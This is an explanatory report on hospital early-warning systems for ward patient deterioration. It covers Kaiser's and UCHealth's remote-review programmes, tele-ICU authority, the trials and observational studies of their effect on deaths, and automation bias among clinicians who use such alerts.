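The bedside nurse was closest and could check the man within a minute, but she had seven other patients that night. UCHealth, a Colorado hospital system, first sent its alerts to bedside nurses. The Colorado Sun (2023) reports that a three-month pilot did not find more sepsis or find it earlier. Staff told the project's leaders that they were fully occupied with patients who were already sick and found it hard to think about who might be sick in 12 hours. Some nurses were so busy that they wrote vital signs on their arms and entered them at the end of the shift, which set off a batch of late alerts. According to CU Anschutz's *Closer Monitoring Reduces Sepsis Death*,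 only bedside nurses could see the sepsis alerts in an early version of the system, so nobody else could catch one that a busy nurse missed.

Some hospitals, such as RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey, send alerts straight to the rapid response team. This saves a step, but the team has to deal with every false alert itself. *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients* (Subbe, Duller and Bellomo, 2017) reports that notifications rose from 19 to 23 per 100 patients after a British hospital began relaying abnormal vital signs to its team automatically.

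A remote reviewer adds a step but has no bedside duties to finish first. AACN's *Surviving Sepsis With Tele-ICU Surveillance* describes a health system that moved its sepsis screening from bedside nurses to a tele-ICU nurse after the alerts caused fatigue. The best-studied programme of this kind is at Kaiser Permanente Northern California, which owns 21 hospitals.

### The Advance Alert Monitor

Starting in November 2013, software at two Kaiser hospitals calculated each ward patient's risk every six hours and showed it on the screen where staff open their patient lists. *Incorporating an Early Detection System Into Routine Clinical Practice* (Dummett, Adams and colleagues, 2016) describes how staff responded to an alert. The rapid response nurse took fresh vital signs, examined the patient and told the doctor, who reviewed the chart and went to the bedside. Because the score estimated risk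 over the next 12 hours, staff handled these alerts after cardiac arrests and ordinary rapid response calls. They had to evaluate about 10 to 12 patients for each one who deteriorated, a workload the clinicians had accepted beforehand.

The six-hour cycle was a weakness. At one of the two hospitals, the scores updated at 10:00, 16:00, 22:00 and 04:00, so the surgical patient, whose infection turned into sepsis around midnight, would have had no new score until 04:00.

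When Kaiser extended the programme to its other 19 hospitals, it made the scores hourly and took them off the screens of frontline staff. Paulson, Dummett and colleagues (2020), in *What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done*, explain that it placed a remote nurse between the score and the rapid response team. An alert now goes through five steps:

1. Each hour, software reads almost 100 items in the patient's record and estimates the risk of death on the ward or an unplanned transfer to intensive care in the next 12 hours. A risk of 8% or more triggers an alert.
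2. A remote nurse reviews the chart and contacts the rapid response nurse at the patient's hospital.
3. The two nurses go through the case together. The rapid response nurse then assesses the patient and contacts the doctor.
4. The doctor decides whether to step up treatment, which can include a move to intensive care, or to arrange an urgent palliative care consultation, or both.
5. The remote nurse keeps checking the chart to make sure that the hospital staff have followed the protocol.

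Published accounts differ on whether the remote nurse may dismiss an alert. Paulson and colleagues write that the nurse reviews the chart and then calls the hospital, and they mention no exceptions. In *Advance Alert Monitor Program* (2023), the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) says the nurse uses the review to decide whether to call, and Kaiser Permanente says the same. None of them reports how many alerts the remote nurses close without a call, or what happened to those patients.

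The nurses handle more than 16,000 alerts a year, or about two per hospital per day. That is a light load for the rapid response nurse, who has no regular patients. Kaiser decided that each hospital needed 4.2 full-time-equivalent nurses for this role. At 40 hours a week each, that keeps one nurse on duty at all times, with no allowance for holidays or sickness.

The rapid response nurse has three hours from the alert to assess the patient, consult the doctor and document the response. AHRQ reports that compliance has consistently been over 90%. Three hours is reasonable for a warning that comes 12 hours ahead, but the surgical patient went to intensive care six hours after his vital signs first became worrying. A nurse who used the full three hours after an alert at 01:00 would have reached him at 04:00, when his next observations were due anyway.

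At the alert threshold, the score detects only 49% of deteriorations, so staff still need to call for help when they are worried about a patient with a low score. Kaiser kept all the usual ways of calling for help during the pilot.

### Deaths before and after the rollout

The 19 hospitals started using the system at different times between August 2016 and January 2019. Kaiser researchers led by Gabriel Escobar could therefore compare patients who triggered alerts at hospitals using the system with patients who would have triggered them at hospitals that had not yet started. They calculated both groups' scores afterwards from the records. Kaiser Permanente's *Real-time in-hospital alerts associated with lower patient mortality* summarises the results, which appeared in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2020.

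| | System in use | System not yet in use |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays that reached the alert threshold | 15,487 | 28,462 |
| Died within 30 days of the alert | 15.8% | 20.4% |
| Admitted to intensive care | 17.7% | 20.9% |

After adjustment for age, severity of illness, other diseases and the general trend over time, the risk of death was 16% lower with the system (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%). Deaths among patients who never triggered an alert hardly changed, so there was no sign that the programme had drawn attention away from them. (AHRQ wrongly describes the two pilot hospitals as the group that received the system. The main analysis left them out because they had used a different protocol.)

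This is good evidence for a hospital programme, but weaker than a randomised trial. Kaiser chose the order of the hospitals mostly for practical reasons and drew lots only among the first three. Patients treated under the system came on average from later years, so any other improvement in care would make the system look better unless the adjustment for time removed the effect completely. The raw death rate after an alert was lower in all 19 hospitals once the system was running, but either an effective system or a general decline in deaths would produce that result. The analysis also counted patients as alive if their follow-up ended early, which would slightly favour the system because every hospital was using it by the end of the study.

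The researchers could not determine how the programme might have saved lives. They found no clinically significant differences in how often staff measured vital signs or in the treatments patients received, and they could not rule out a broad change in hospital culture. Patients were less likely to die without a palliative care referral, but that doesn't explain why fewer died. The programme combined an algorithm, remote review, a round-the-clock rapid response nurse and new rules for palliative care. The study can't separate their effects, so a hospital that bought only an algorithm shouldn't expect the same result.

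Kaiser's claim that the system prevented 520 deaths a year during the study also needs qualification. The adjusted difference in deaths was 3.8 percentage points, which comes to about 590 deaths avoided among the 15,487 stays under the system over the two and a half years of the rollout. The figure of 520 a year makes more sense as an estimate for all the hospitals running the system at once. Its confidence interval is 209 to 831, and even the low end would be a large benefit.

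### UCHealth's remote nurses and cameras

After its bedside pilot failed, UCHealth sent the system's alerts to its Virtual Health Center, in an office building in Aurora. UCHealth's *Artificial intelligence and human skill combine to help patients avoid ICU* (2022) reports that the system flagged 61 patients a day for every one or two who deteriorated. UCHealth's leaders refused to reduce the number of alerts by raising the threshold because they didn't want to miss anyone.

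Each remote nurse at UCHealth watches up to 500 patients on six monitors, according to The Colorado Sun. When an alert arrives, the nurse can open the chart, look into the room through a camera and decide whether to contact the bedside staff. The nurse can dismiss an alert alone. Becker's Hospital Review's *How UCHealth monitors 22K hospital beds with AI* reports that three or four nurses are on duty for 14 hospitals. UCHealth's *Virtual Health adds another level of safety, benefitting patients*, an older account of its virtual ICU, says that remote doctors can direct treatment if a problem is serious enough.

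One argument for having remote staff review alerts is that they get more practice. UCHealth (2024) states that a bedside nurse may care for a patient with sepsis every month or two, while the remote staff see several sepsis alerts an hour. Most of those alerts are presumably false, but they still give the staff practice in telling true alerts from false ones, which is the skill a reviewer needs.

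UCHealth illustrates the system with the case of a 56-year-old man recovering from heart surgery on an ordinary ward. He had seemed fine, and his nurse had spent the morning on a sicker patient. The remote centre told her that he was breathing fast and that his blood oxygen had dropped to 86%. She found an abnormal heartbeat, ordered tests, gave him more oxygen and corrected his low potassium and magnesium. He went home the next day.

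The account doesn't mention a camera, but one could help in a case like this. A reading of 86% can come from a patient who is struggling to breathe or from a finger sensor that has slipped. A look into the room might show the loose sensor, or a man sitting upright and gasping. It would also show whether a nurse was already with him, which would make a call unnecessary. It would not have revealed his abnormal heartbeat or low potassium, which someone had to find by examining him and testing his blood.

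UCHealth has found the cameras most useful after the call. In Healthcare IT News' *UCHealth slashes code blues up to 70% with telehealth technologies*, UCHealth managers say remote staff used to follow a deteriorating patient by phone and text message, which kept interrupting the people treating them. With a camera, remote staff can see what is happening and join in only when needed. UCHealth (2024) reports having about 1,000 cameras, some in ceilings and some on carts that technicians wheel in. Staff tell the patient or family that the camera is on, and it stays on for six hours unless the patient moves to another level of care. Diana Breyer, a chief medical officer there, gives the example of a patient who gets fluids for low blood pressure and then has no blood pressure check for four hours. The remote staff are there to make sure someone repeats the measurement.

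In about 2023, UCHealth also began allowing the remote team to call the hospital's rapid response team directly, without first discussing the patient with the ward, if warning signs recur within 60 minutes. UCHealth's *Creating space and time for the art of nursing* (2026) reports that the virtual ICU identified and called 4,500 rapid response incidents in the 2026 fiscal year, 27% of the total. The remote centre calls a much larger share of inpatient sepsis alerts, 95.4%.

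### UCHealth's claims and the published study

The published evidence on UCHealth's programme is much more limited than its publicity. *The Case for Virtual Sepsis Surveillance and Intervention* (Davis, Faruki and colleagues, 2022) compared 335 cases of hospital-onset sepsis from before the programme with 231 from after it. The median time to antibiotics fell from 92 to 59 minutes, and mortality fell from 30% to 21%.

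There was no comparison group, so other changes in care could explain some or all of the improvement. The death rate can also fall without any lives being saved if remote nurses find mild cases that staff would previously have missed, because the average case is then less severe. The faster antibiotic treatment is more convincing because it was the programme's aim, although earlier recognition of mild cases could affect that figure too.

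UCHealth's own estimates of lives saved are larger, but what they measure has changed over time. In 2022 it estimated 211 lives a year. In 2023 it told The Colorado Sun that the sepsis alerts saved 375 lives and other tools more than 800. In 2024 it gave a total of about 1,000. UCHealth (2025) then claimed to prevent at least 1,000 more sepsis deaths a year than hospitals with average death rates. This compares UCHealth with other hospitals, whose patients may differ, rather than with its own past. The American Hospital Association's *Technology-enabled Care* (2026) presents the programme as a success but relies on UCHealth's own article, so it adds no independent support.

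UCHealth also reports that cardiac and respiratory arrests outside intensive care fell by 25% to 70%, depending on location. These were early internal figures, and arrests on ordinary wards are rare enough that one hospital's count can vary widely by chance.

UCHealth says that its reviewers' filtering made the system 30 times more accurate, so that a patient they call about has a better than even chance of deteriorating within 12 hours. If one flagged patient in 61 deteriorates, a thirtyfold improvement does raise that chance to about 50%. But UCHealth counts an unplanned transfer to intensive care as deterioration, and a call from a critical-care nurse may itself lead to a transfer. UCHealth also doesn't report how many patients deteriorated after a reviewer decided not to call.

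### How much authority tele-ICU doctors hold

In intensive care, a remote doctor may be able to treat the patient without asking anyone. *Managed Critical Care* (2023) examined whether this authority affects outcomes, using records from 2014 and 2015 in a database covering more than 200 US hospitals. In the hospitals that used this scheme, bedside doctors gave the remote team one of three levels of authority for each patient:

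- to act only in an emergency, such as a cardiac arrest
- to act in emergencies and to apply agreed best practices
- to intervene fully, without consulting the bedside doctor first

The study analysed the patients who stayed at the same level throughout, about 85% of the 82,049 with a recorded level. After adjustment for age, severity and other factors, the odds of dying in hospital were 1.25 times as high for patients at the two higher levels as for those at the emergency-only level. If 10% of patients at the emergency-only level died, that would mean about 12% of comparable patients at the higher levels died.

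The paper suggests that doctors hand over more authority for patients who are getting worse. That is plausible, and the severity score would not capture a decline after admission. But the paper also concludes that more remote authority does not harm patients, which its data can't show. Higher mortality could reflect sicker patients, worse decisions or both. Hospitals also interpreted the levels differently, and the analysis did not account for which hospital a patient was in. A hospital with high mortality that gave remote doctors full authority over everyone would have made full authority look dangerous.

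The level of authority chosen was also strongly linked to the type of bedside doctor, so it may depend partly on who fills in the form. According to the paper's discussion, the odds of granting more than emergency authority were 2.4 times as high for consulting doctors as for managing doctors, perhaps because consulting doctors were less involved with the patient. However, the abstract can be read as giving the opposite direction.

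*Managed Critical Care* cites a 2021 review with contrary findings. The review found that tele-ICUs with authority to make decisions significantly reduced deaths in intensive care, but showed little advantage in overall hospital deaths or length of stay. It is therefore unclear whether giving remote doctors more authority helps. It does save time when nobody at the bedside can give an order, as was the case when the surgical patient waited half an hour for a doctor.

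### What a reviewer needs

A remote nurse who receives only a number can do little except pass it on. To judge an alert, the nurse needs to know which measurements raised the score and how old they are. At 01:00 the surgical patient's display might have shown that his breathing rate had risen from 16 to 21 and his pulse from 92 to 104, and that his blood pressure was last taken three hours earlier. A nurse who saw those measurements, rather than just a risk of 9%, would have reason to ask for a full set of observations.

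The reviewer also needs to see the trend and what staff have already done. A new abnormality is more worrying than a long-standing one. If the patient received oxygen ten minutes ago, someone has recognised the problem and another call may only interrupt them.

Seeing the patient helps most when it can settle a specific doubt, such as whether a sensor has come off. But it can also be falsely reassuring. At 01:00, a reviewer looking through a camera would have seen what the surgical patient's nurse saw, a man who looked asleep. Reviewers shouldn't dismiss an alert just because the patient looks calm when the measurements are getting worse.

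A hospital also needs to record each dismissal and the reason for it, because a reviewer's mistakes are otherwise very hard to see. For example, if 10 of 100 alerts are for patients who will deteriorate, and the reviewer passes on 20 alerts, including 8 of those 10, the PPV rises from 10% to 40%. The bedside staff notice that the calls are much more useful, but not that the reviewer closed the alerts for two patients who will deteriorate. These misses add to the algorithm's own. If an algorithm catches 49% of deteriorations, as Kaiser's does, and a reviewer passes on 80% of those, the bedside team hears about only 39%.

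Kaiser's three-hour rule creates a record of how the rapid response nurse answered an alert, but a hospital also needs a record of how staff handled alerts that never reached that nurse. *Managed Critical Care* calls on hospitals to record remote and bedside teams' decisions systematically so that researchers can study them.

The form has to be short. Kaiser's pilot hospitals started with a checklist covering every organ system, which annoyed doctors who already knew the patient. After more than 30 versions, Dummett and colleagues settled on a note with only the main risk to the patient and the plan for reducing it. A reviewer dismissing an alert could likewise record only the reason and when someone will look again. If the reviewer had closed the 01:00 alert as "asleep, recheck at 02:00", the surgical patient would have been due another check two hours before his next observations.

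## Do patients do better when these systems are used?

Even a correct alert that reaches the bedside within minutes may not help the patient. The bedside team may already know about the problem or have no further treatment to offer. To find out whether a system helps, researchers have to compare its patients with similar patients treated without it. Much of the disagreement between studies comes from differences in how they choose this comparison group.

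Suppose a hospital installs a warning system, and the death rate among its sepsis patients falls from 20% to 16%. If the rate at a neighbouring hospital without the system fell from 20% to 17% over the same years, most of the improvement probably had another cause. The table lists the main study designs, roughly from strongest to weakest.

| Design | Who is compared | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
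| Randomised trial | Patients, rooms or whole units assigned by chance | People may move between groups, and rare events require a very large trial |
| Regression discontinuity | Patients just above and just below the alert threshold | The result applies only to patients near the threshold |
| Units with and without the system over the same period | Patients in different units | The units may have differed from the start |
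| Before and after | Patients in the same hospital in two periods | Anything else that changed can affect the result |
| Alerts with and without a response | Patients whose alerts staff acted on, and the rest | Staff choose which patients to act on |

### Remote intensive care

TELESCOPE, a trial in 30 Brazilian ICUs, randomly assigned units to usual care or to daily rounds led over video by a remote critical-care specialist. The trial's analysis plan, *Statistical analysis of a cluster-randomized clinical trial*, lists length of stay in intensive care as the main outcome and deaths in hospital among the other outcomes. The rounds did not significantly reduce either. They also did not improve measures of how well staff followed good practice, according to *Statistical analysis plan for a stepped-wedge cluster randomized clinical trial*, which describes a follow-up trial.

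The same plan summarises ERIC, a randomised trial of a remote quality-improvement programme in the Berlin area. The programme got staff to follow performance standards more closely, but clinical outcomes did not improve.

Earlier studies without randomisation were far more positive. Simeone, Condit and Nadler describe several in *Do Not Give Up Your Stethoscopes Yet* (2022). Rosenfeld and colleagues reported that adjusted ICU deaths fell by 46% to 68% after an ICU introduced continuous remote monitoring by specialists. Lilly and colleagues found lower mortality and shorter stays in an analysis of 118,990 patients. Willmitch and colleagues found that deaths and length of stay in ten ICUs fell further in each of the three years after telemedicine began. The staff may have become better at using the service, but a general improvement in intensive care would produce the same pattern.

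The results differ partly because TELESCOPE tested daily remote rounds rather than continuous monitoring. If a patient's blood pressure starts to fall at 01:00, staff at a hub that monitors patients all night could respond at once, but a remote doctor who joins at 10:00 is nine hours late. The remote team in another of Lilly's studies also had full authority over treatment. TELESCOPE is therefore good evidence against a large benefit from daily remote rounds, but weak evidence about round-the-clock hubs. No randomised trial appears to have tested such a hub.

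Study design probably explains part of the difference too. Another Brazilian study, *Impact of Tele-Intensive Care Units on the Clinical Outcomes*, examined daily remote rounds for COVID-19 patients, a service much like TELESCOPE's. Patients whom the remote specialist discussed on a larger share of their ICU days had lower mortality and shorter stays. But a patient who arrives in the evening and dies before morning has no rounds, so early deaths can make missed rounds look harmful. ICUs that held rounds every day may also have been better run. Since this observational study found a benefit from rounds and a randomised trial found none, the older results for continuous monitoring may also be inflated.

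According to its protocol, *Evaluation of the clinical impact of different telemedicine practices*, TELESCOPE 2 adds a wider team of remote staff and a quality and safety programme to the daily rounds, so it won't settle whether continuous monitoring helps patients. All 25 ICUs receive the service, but they start at different, randomly assigned times between January 2024 and January 2026. This stepped-wedge design lets researchers compare ICUs that have started with ICUs still waiting.

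The most recent positive report is a before-and-after comparison presented at a chest-medicine meeting in October 2026. Hornick reports that stays at four safety-net hospitals, which treat many poor and uninsured patients, were 1.7 days shorter 18 months after a tele-ICU began than before. Chima-Melton, who discussed the findings, runs a tele-ICU company. Earlier recognition of complications could explain the shorter stays, but so could milder cases, faster discharge to nursing homes or more transfers to other hospitals. Stays also get shorter when patients die sooner, so length of stay is a poor measure of benefit unless deaths are reported with it.

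Semuels reports experts' concern that care can suffer when hospitals rely on remote doctors. Testing that concern would require comparing a remote doctor with a doctor at the bedside. TELESCOPE and the before-and-after studies instead compared remote care with whatever an ICU had before.

### Randomised trials of alerts

Few algorithms are tested in a trial. *Smart Cardiac ICU* (Azamfirei, Veres and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 1,263 studies in which only 2% of AI models were judged ready for clinical integration.

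One early trial showed that accurate alerts can fail to help. Bailey and colleagues studied 19,116 patients at a US hospital between 2007 and 2011, and sent some alerts to the nurse manager in real time. The alerts were highly specific for death and transfer to intensive care. But patients whose alerts reached the nurse manager were as likely to die or be transferred as those whose alerts did not, according to the review *Predicting Patient Deterioration*. A nurse manager may not be the best person to examine a patient, so the trial is weaker evidence about alerts in general than about alerts sent this way.

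PM-IMPACCT tested a display called CoMET on an 85-bed heart ward at the University of Virginia. CoMET analyses the heart tracing, vital signs and laboratory results, and updates a picture of the patient's risk every 15 minutes. The trial's protocol, *Predictive Monitoring–Impact in Acute Care Cardiology Trial (PM-IMPACCT)* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2021), cites earlier evidence that gave some reason to expect a benefit. In a randomised trial of more than 3,000 very small newborns, displaying a risk score based on heart rate reduced deaths by 20%.

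The Virginia researchers randomised groups of rooms every two months. Staff could see CoMET scores only for patients in rooms assigned to display them. If a score rose by 2 or more within three hours, the guidance suggested that a nurse assess the patient, but staff did not have to respond. The main outcome was the number of hours without a deterioration event in the 21 days after admission.

In *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration*, Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues (2026) report that the display made no difference to the main outcome across 10,422 inpatient visits. However, staff moved 11% of patients into or out of display beds, and Keim-Malpass and colleagues report that sicker patients tended to move towards the display. Because the analysis dropped patients once they moved, the comparison group lost some of its sickest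 patients, which could have hidden a benefit. The outcome was also insensitive, because anyone discharged without an event received the full 504 hours, so most patients in both groups probably had the same result.

The moves suggest that staff valued the display, but they aren't evidence that it helped patients. CoMET has no clear result in children either. Cardiac arrests became less frequent after a children's ICU introduced it, but Spaeder, Lee and colleagues found that the decrease could easily have been due to chance (*Incidence of cardiac arrest following implementation of a predictive analytics display*).

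### CONCERN

The largest positive trial tested CONCERN, a score based on how nurses chart. A worried nurse tends to check a patient more often and write more notes, even before the vital signs become clearly abnormal. CONCERN uses these patterns to predict deterioration over the next 24 hours. It shows a green, yellow or red icon beside the patient's name in the electronic record, where the patient's nurses and doctors can see it. The icon updates hourly and doesn't interrupt anyone.

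CONCERN shows a nurse's worry to a doctor who may not have seen the patient for hours, rather than repeating the doctor's own suspicions, as some scores do. It only works if the nurse is worried, so the surgical patient's icon might well have stayed green at 01:00, when his nurse thought he was asleep and had no reason to chart anything extra.

In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (2024), Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues randomised 74 units in four US hospitals, half to show the icon and half to continue as usual. Rules for calling for help stayed the same in both groups. The trial covered 60,893 hospital stays and excluded patients in palliative care or with do-not-resuscitate orders.

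| | CONCERN | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 33,024 | 27,869 |
| Deaths counted | 181 (0.55%) | 265 (0.95%) |

After adjustment, the risk of death at any given time was 36% lower with CONCERN (95% confidence interval 22% to 47%). NEJM Journal Watch estimates that this prevented one death for every 250 patients, but that figure comes from the unadjusted percentages, which don't account for the fact that the usual-care group happened to include 12 ICUs, compared with 9 in the CONCERN group. Applying the adjusted reduction to the usual-care death rate gives about one in 300, which would still be a large benefit from displaying an icon.

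The reduction in deaths may be overstated because the researchers counted a death only if it was the patient's first serious event. If a patient had an unplanned transfer to intensive care and died there a week later, they counted the transfer but not the death. The adjusted risk of such a transfer was 25% higher with CONCERN, so this rule probably excluded more deaths from the CONCERN group. However, earlier transfers may be how the score saved lives. Counting all deaths in hospital would help to separate the two explanations.

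Patients also moved between units with and without the icon, so the researchers dropped their plan to compare whole units and assigned each event to the unit where the patient had spent most of that 12-hour shift. The preprint reported that stays were 11.2% shorter, but a later correction reduced the difference to about 4%.

### The trials together

*Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 randomised trials and found no type of monitoring that clearly reduced deaths or transfers to intensive care. Its two main analyses each pooled six trials, with more than 13,000 observations. In the table, an odds ratio below 1 favours the new system, and the brackets give the 95% credible interval, the range that probably contains the true value.

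| Compared with usual care | Odds ratio for death | Odds ratio for unplanned transfer to intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts based on fixed rules | 0.91 (0.35–2.30) | 1.20 (0.56–2.59) |
| Alerts or displays from predictive models | 1.22 (0.61–2.31) | 0.95 (0.58–1.52) |
| Continuous monitoring of vital signs | 0.70 (0.36–1.29) | 0.70 (0.37–1.28) |

The intervals are so wide that each type could prevent many deaths or cause some. Yin and colleagues rate their confidence in all of these comparisons as very low. The 1.22 for predictive models is poor evidence of harm, partly because it includes data from PM-IMPACCT, in which bed moves were selective. The table's figures don't include CONCERN, the largest favourable trial, because it covered intensive care as well as ordinary wards.

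### Just above and just below the threshold

When a trial isn't possible, researchers can get a fairly convincing comparison from a hospital's alert threshold, using a regression-discontinuity study. Suppose an alert goes out when a patient's score reaches 65. A patient who peaks at 64 is about as ill as one who peaks at 66, but only the second triggers the alert. Researchers plot the rate of bad outcomes at each score and look for a sudden change at 65. Illness should rise smoothly across the threshold, so a sudden change there is probably an effect of the alert.

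*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) studied the use of the Epic Deterioration Index on four general medicine units of one academic hospital. When a patient's score crossed a threshold, an alert brought nurses and doctors together to discuss the patient. The main analysis compared patients just above and just below the threshold, who made up 963 of the 9,938 admitted. Escalations, defined as a call to the rapid response team, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest, were 10.4 percentage points less common among those just above it.

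The confidence interval runs from 0.8 to 20.1 points, so the true effect could be negligible. The researchers found no jump at the threshold in the other patient characteristics they measured, which supports the comparison. The estimate doesn't apply to patients with much higher scores, who are in the most danger.

The number of escalations is also hard to interpret. If an alert has already brought a doctor to the bedside, nobody needs to call the rapid response team, so escalations fall even if the patient is no better. In other studies, more escalation was the intended effect. CONCERN had more unplanned ICU transfers and fewer deaths, and the next two studies also found more escalation. A hospital therefore can't judge a warning system by counting emergency calls or transfers without also counting deaths and arrests.

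### Comparisons without randomisation

At Mount Sinai in New York, researchers generated alerts for 2,740 patients on four medical and surgical units but sent them to staff for only some. Patients whose teams received the alerts were 43% more likely to have their care escalated, according to Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives*. They were also more likely to get drugs to support the heart and circulation, and less likely to die within 30 days.

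Studying both groups over the same period avoids much of the problem with before-and-after studies, but with only four units, one good team of nurses could account for a difference between the groups. The COVID-19 pandemic also ended the study early. Mount Sinai has since started using the algorithm on its step-down units, which care for patients who need less than intensive care but more than an ordinary ward provides. A team of critical-care doctors now visits the 15 patients with the highest scores each day, which limits the number of visits whatever the PPV.

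RWJBarnabas Health reported a large fall in deaths in NEJM AI in July 2026. The study covered 23,132 high-risk patients in 11 hospitals, before and after the hospitals introduced alerts from the Epic index. The index recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes, and a patient who enters the highest-risk category triggers an alert. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* gives these results:

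| High-risk patients | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 23.1% | 18.6% |
| Had a rapid response call | 25.3% | 37.5% |

ICU transfers did not rise significantly. The odds of dying were 24% lower before adjustment for risk and 18% lower after it, so about a quarter of the apparent improvement came from differences between the two groups of patients. Adjustment can only account for differences that the hospitals recorded. For example, if staff began taking vital signs more often, the index might have flagged milder cases, which could also have distorted UCHealth's sepsis figures.

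Besides changing their software, the hospitals trained staff, refined the timing and delivery of alerts at one hospital before extending them to the others, and set up automatic calls to the rapid response team. The researchers attribute the benefit to all of these measures working together. Stephen O'Mahony, a senior author, credited "the partnership around the algorithm" rather than the algorithm itself.

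This explanation is plausible because the Epic index had a lower AUROC than NEWS in the New Haven comparison, so exceptional accuracy is unlikely to explain the fall in deaths. But the study can't show whether the partnership needed this algorithm. A hospital might have done as well by giving its rapid response team the same training and having it respond to NEWS scores. Kaiser's staggered rollout of the Advance Alert Monitor is stronger evidence for such a partnership. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports a 16% lower adjusted risk of death.

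Before-and-after studies are more convincing when they allow for existing trends. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* used earlier data to forecast what sepsis mortality would have been without COMPOSER, the predictor that can return no score. The forecast was 11.39% (interval 9.79% to 13.00%), and the actual rate over the five months after introduction was 9.49%. The actual rate was just below the interval, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but another change in care during those months could still explain the difference. Nurses each received fewer than two alerts a month, and chose "Will Notify MD Immediately" for more than half of them.

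Results can also differ between wards in the same hospital, so a study of one ward can be misleading. *Predicting Patient Deterioration* describes a 2015 study by Evans and colleagues in which deaths fell on one ward after alerts began, but not on another.

The least reliable way to judge whether these systems help is to compare patients whose alerts staff responded to with patients whose alerts they didn't. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* covered 2,906 ward patients who triggered an alert. Staff reassessed or treated 1,409 of them within 24 hours. About 15 of this group (1.06%) had a cardiac arrest on the ward, compared with about 31 of the rest (2.07%). But if a patient's heart stopped an hour after the alert, before anyone had responded, the arrest would apparently have been counted in the group without a response. A few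 such cases could account for much of the difference.

*Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the protocol for VITAL-MD, a stepped-wedge trial planned in several hospitals as a stronger test of this kind of predictor. Some of the researchers work for VUNO, the Seoul company behind the newborn ventilator model.

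### Sensors and cameras

Continuous monitoring had the most favourable estimates in Yin and colleagues' review, with odds of death 30% lower than under usual care. On a ward where 2% of patients die under usual care, that would mean 1.4%, but the credible interval runs from 0.7% to 2.6%. A separate analysis of the most comparable trials, with 927 patients, found a risk ratio of 0.98, or practically no difference. The favourable estimate therefore depends heavily on which trials are included and how they are analysed.

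Hospital stays were 9% shorter with continuous monitoring, but that difference could also be due to chance. In two of the pilot trials, VIGILANCE and TRaCINg, many patients did not get the monitoring as planned, stopped it early or switched groups. These trials can't show how a sensor would affect patients who kept it on, but hospitals would face the same practical problem.

None of the camera, radar or mattress-sensor studies described in earlier sections tested whether the device reduced deaths, cardiac arrests or unplanned transfers, though a trial that did may exist. Yin and colleagues' pooled results don't separate contact-free devices from those attached to the patient, so their favourable estimate for continuous monitoring is not evidence that contact-free devices improve these outcomes.

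*Promoting User Involvement to Foster Technological Citizenship in the Digitizing Healthcare Domain* describes FORSEE, a Dutch collaboration that includes Philips and a hospital in Eindhoven. The team is developing a camera to detect deterioration early and is testing it on a ward for patients recovering from heart surgery.

Proving that such a camera prevents deaths would take a very large trial. Yin and colleagues calculated that about 8,300 patients would be needed to reliably detect a 20% reduction in deaths, which implies a death rate of around 8%. On a ward where 2% of patients die, a standard formula gives about 35,000 patients to detect the same reduction, and more if the trial randomises whole wards. The Eindhoven study of camera accuracy in intensive care had 35 patients. A trial could be smaller if it counted cardiac arrests and unplanned transfers along with deaths, but early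 transfers would again be hard to interpret.

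## When does human oversight fail?

Hospitals rely on people to catch a warning system's mistakes and act on its correct alerts. This oversight can fail in four ways: staff may accept a wrong output, ignore a correct one, never look at a patient the system did not flag, or see a problem when nobody at the bedside can treat it.

### Accepting a wrong output

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when one's own judgement or the evidence contradicts it. A review of AI in psychology, *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, distinguishes errors of commission, in which clinicians follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which clinicians do nothing because the software did not prompt them. On a ward, a false alert usually leads to a visit, during which staff can discover the mistake. A falsely low score is more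 dangerous because a reviewer who believes it has no reason to send anyone.

In a 2023 JAMA experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, 457 US hospital clinicians diagnosed the cause of acute respiratory failure from case descriptions and X-rays. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time. Advice from a deliberately biased model, which for example diagnosed pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older, lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Some clinicians also saw an explanation, an image highlighting the parts of the X-ray that the model had used. This should have exposed the bias, but their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the small difference between the two declines could easily be due to chance.

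A study of mammograms found a much larger effect. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product, according to *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
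|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. But the gap between the columns overstates the harm, because correct suggestions probably raised the figures in the middle column. Radiologists might also check more carefully when a real patient's treatment depends on the answer.

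In the most relevant experiment for deterioration, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025), *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, more than 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses assessed ten past patients, some of whom were heading for an emergency. They used three AI tools that combined predictions and explanations in different ways. With every tool, participants did better than without AI when the algorithm was most correct, and worse when it was most misleading. Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* puts the gain at 50% to 60% and the loss at more than 100%. The average effect on a ward would therefore depend on how often the algorithm is badly wrong, and a hospital can't estimate this effect from the AUROC alone.

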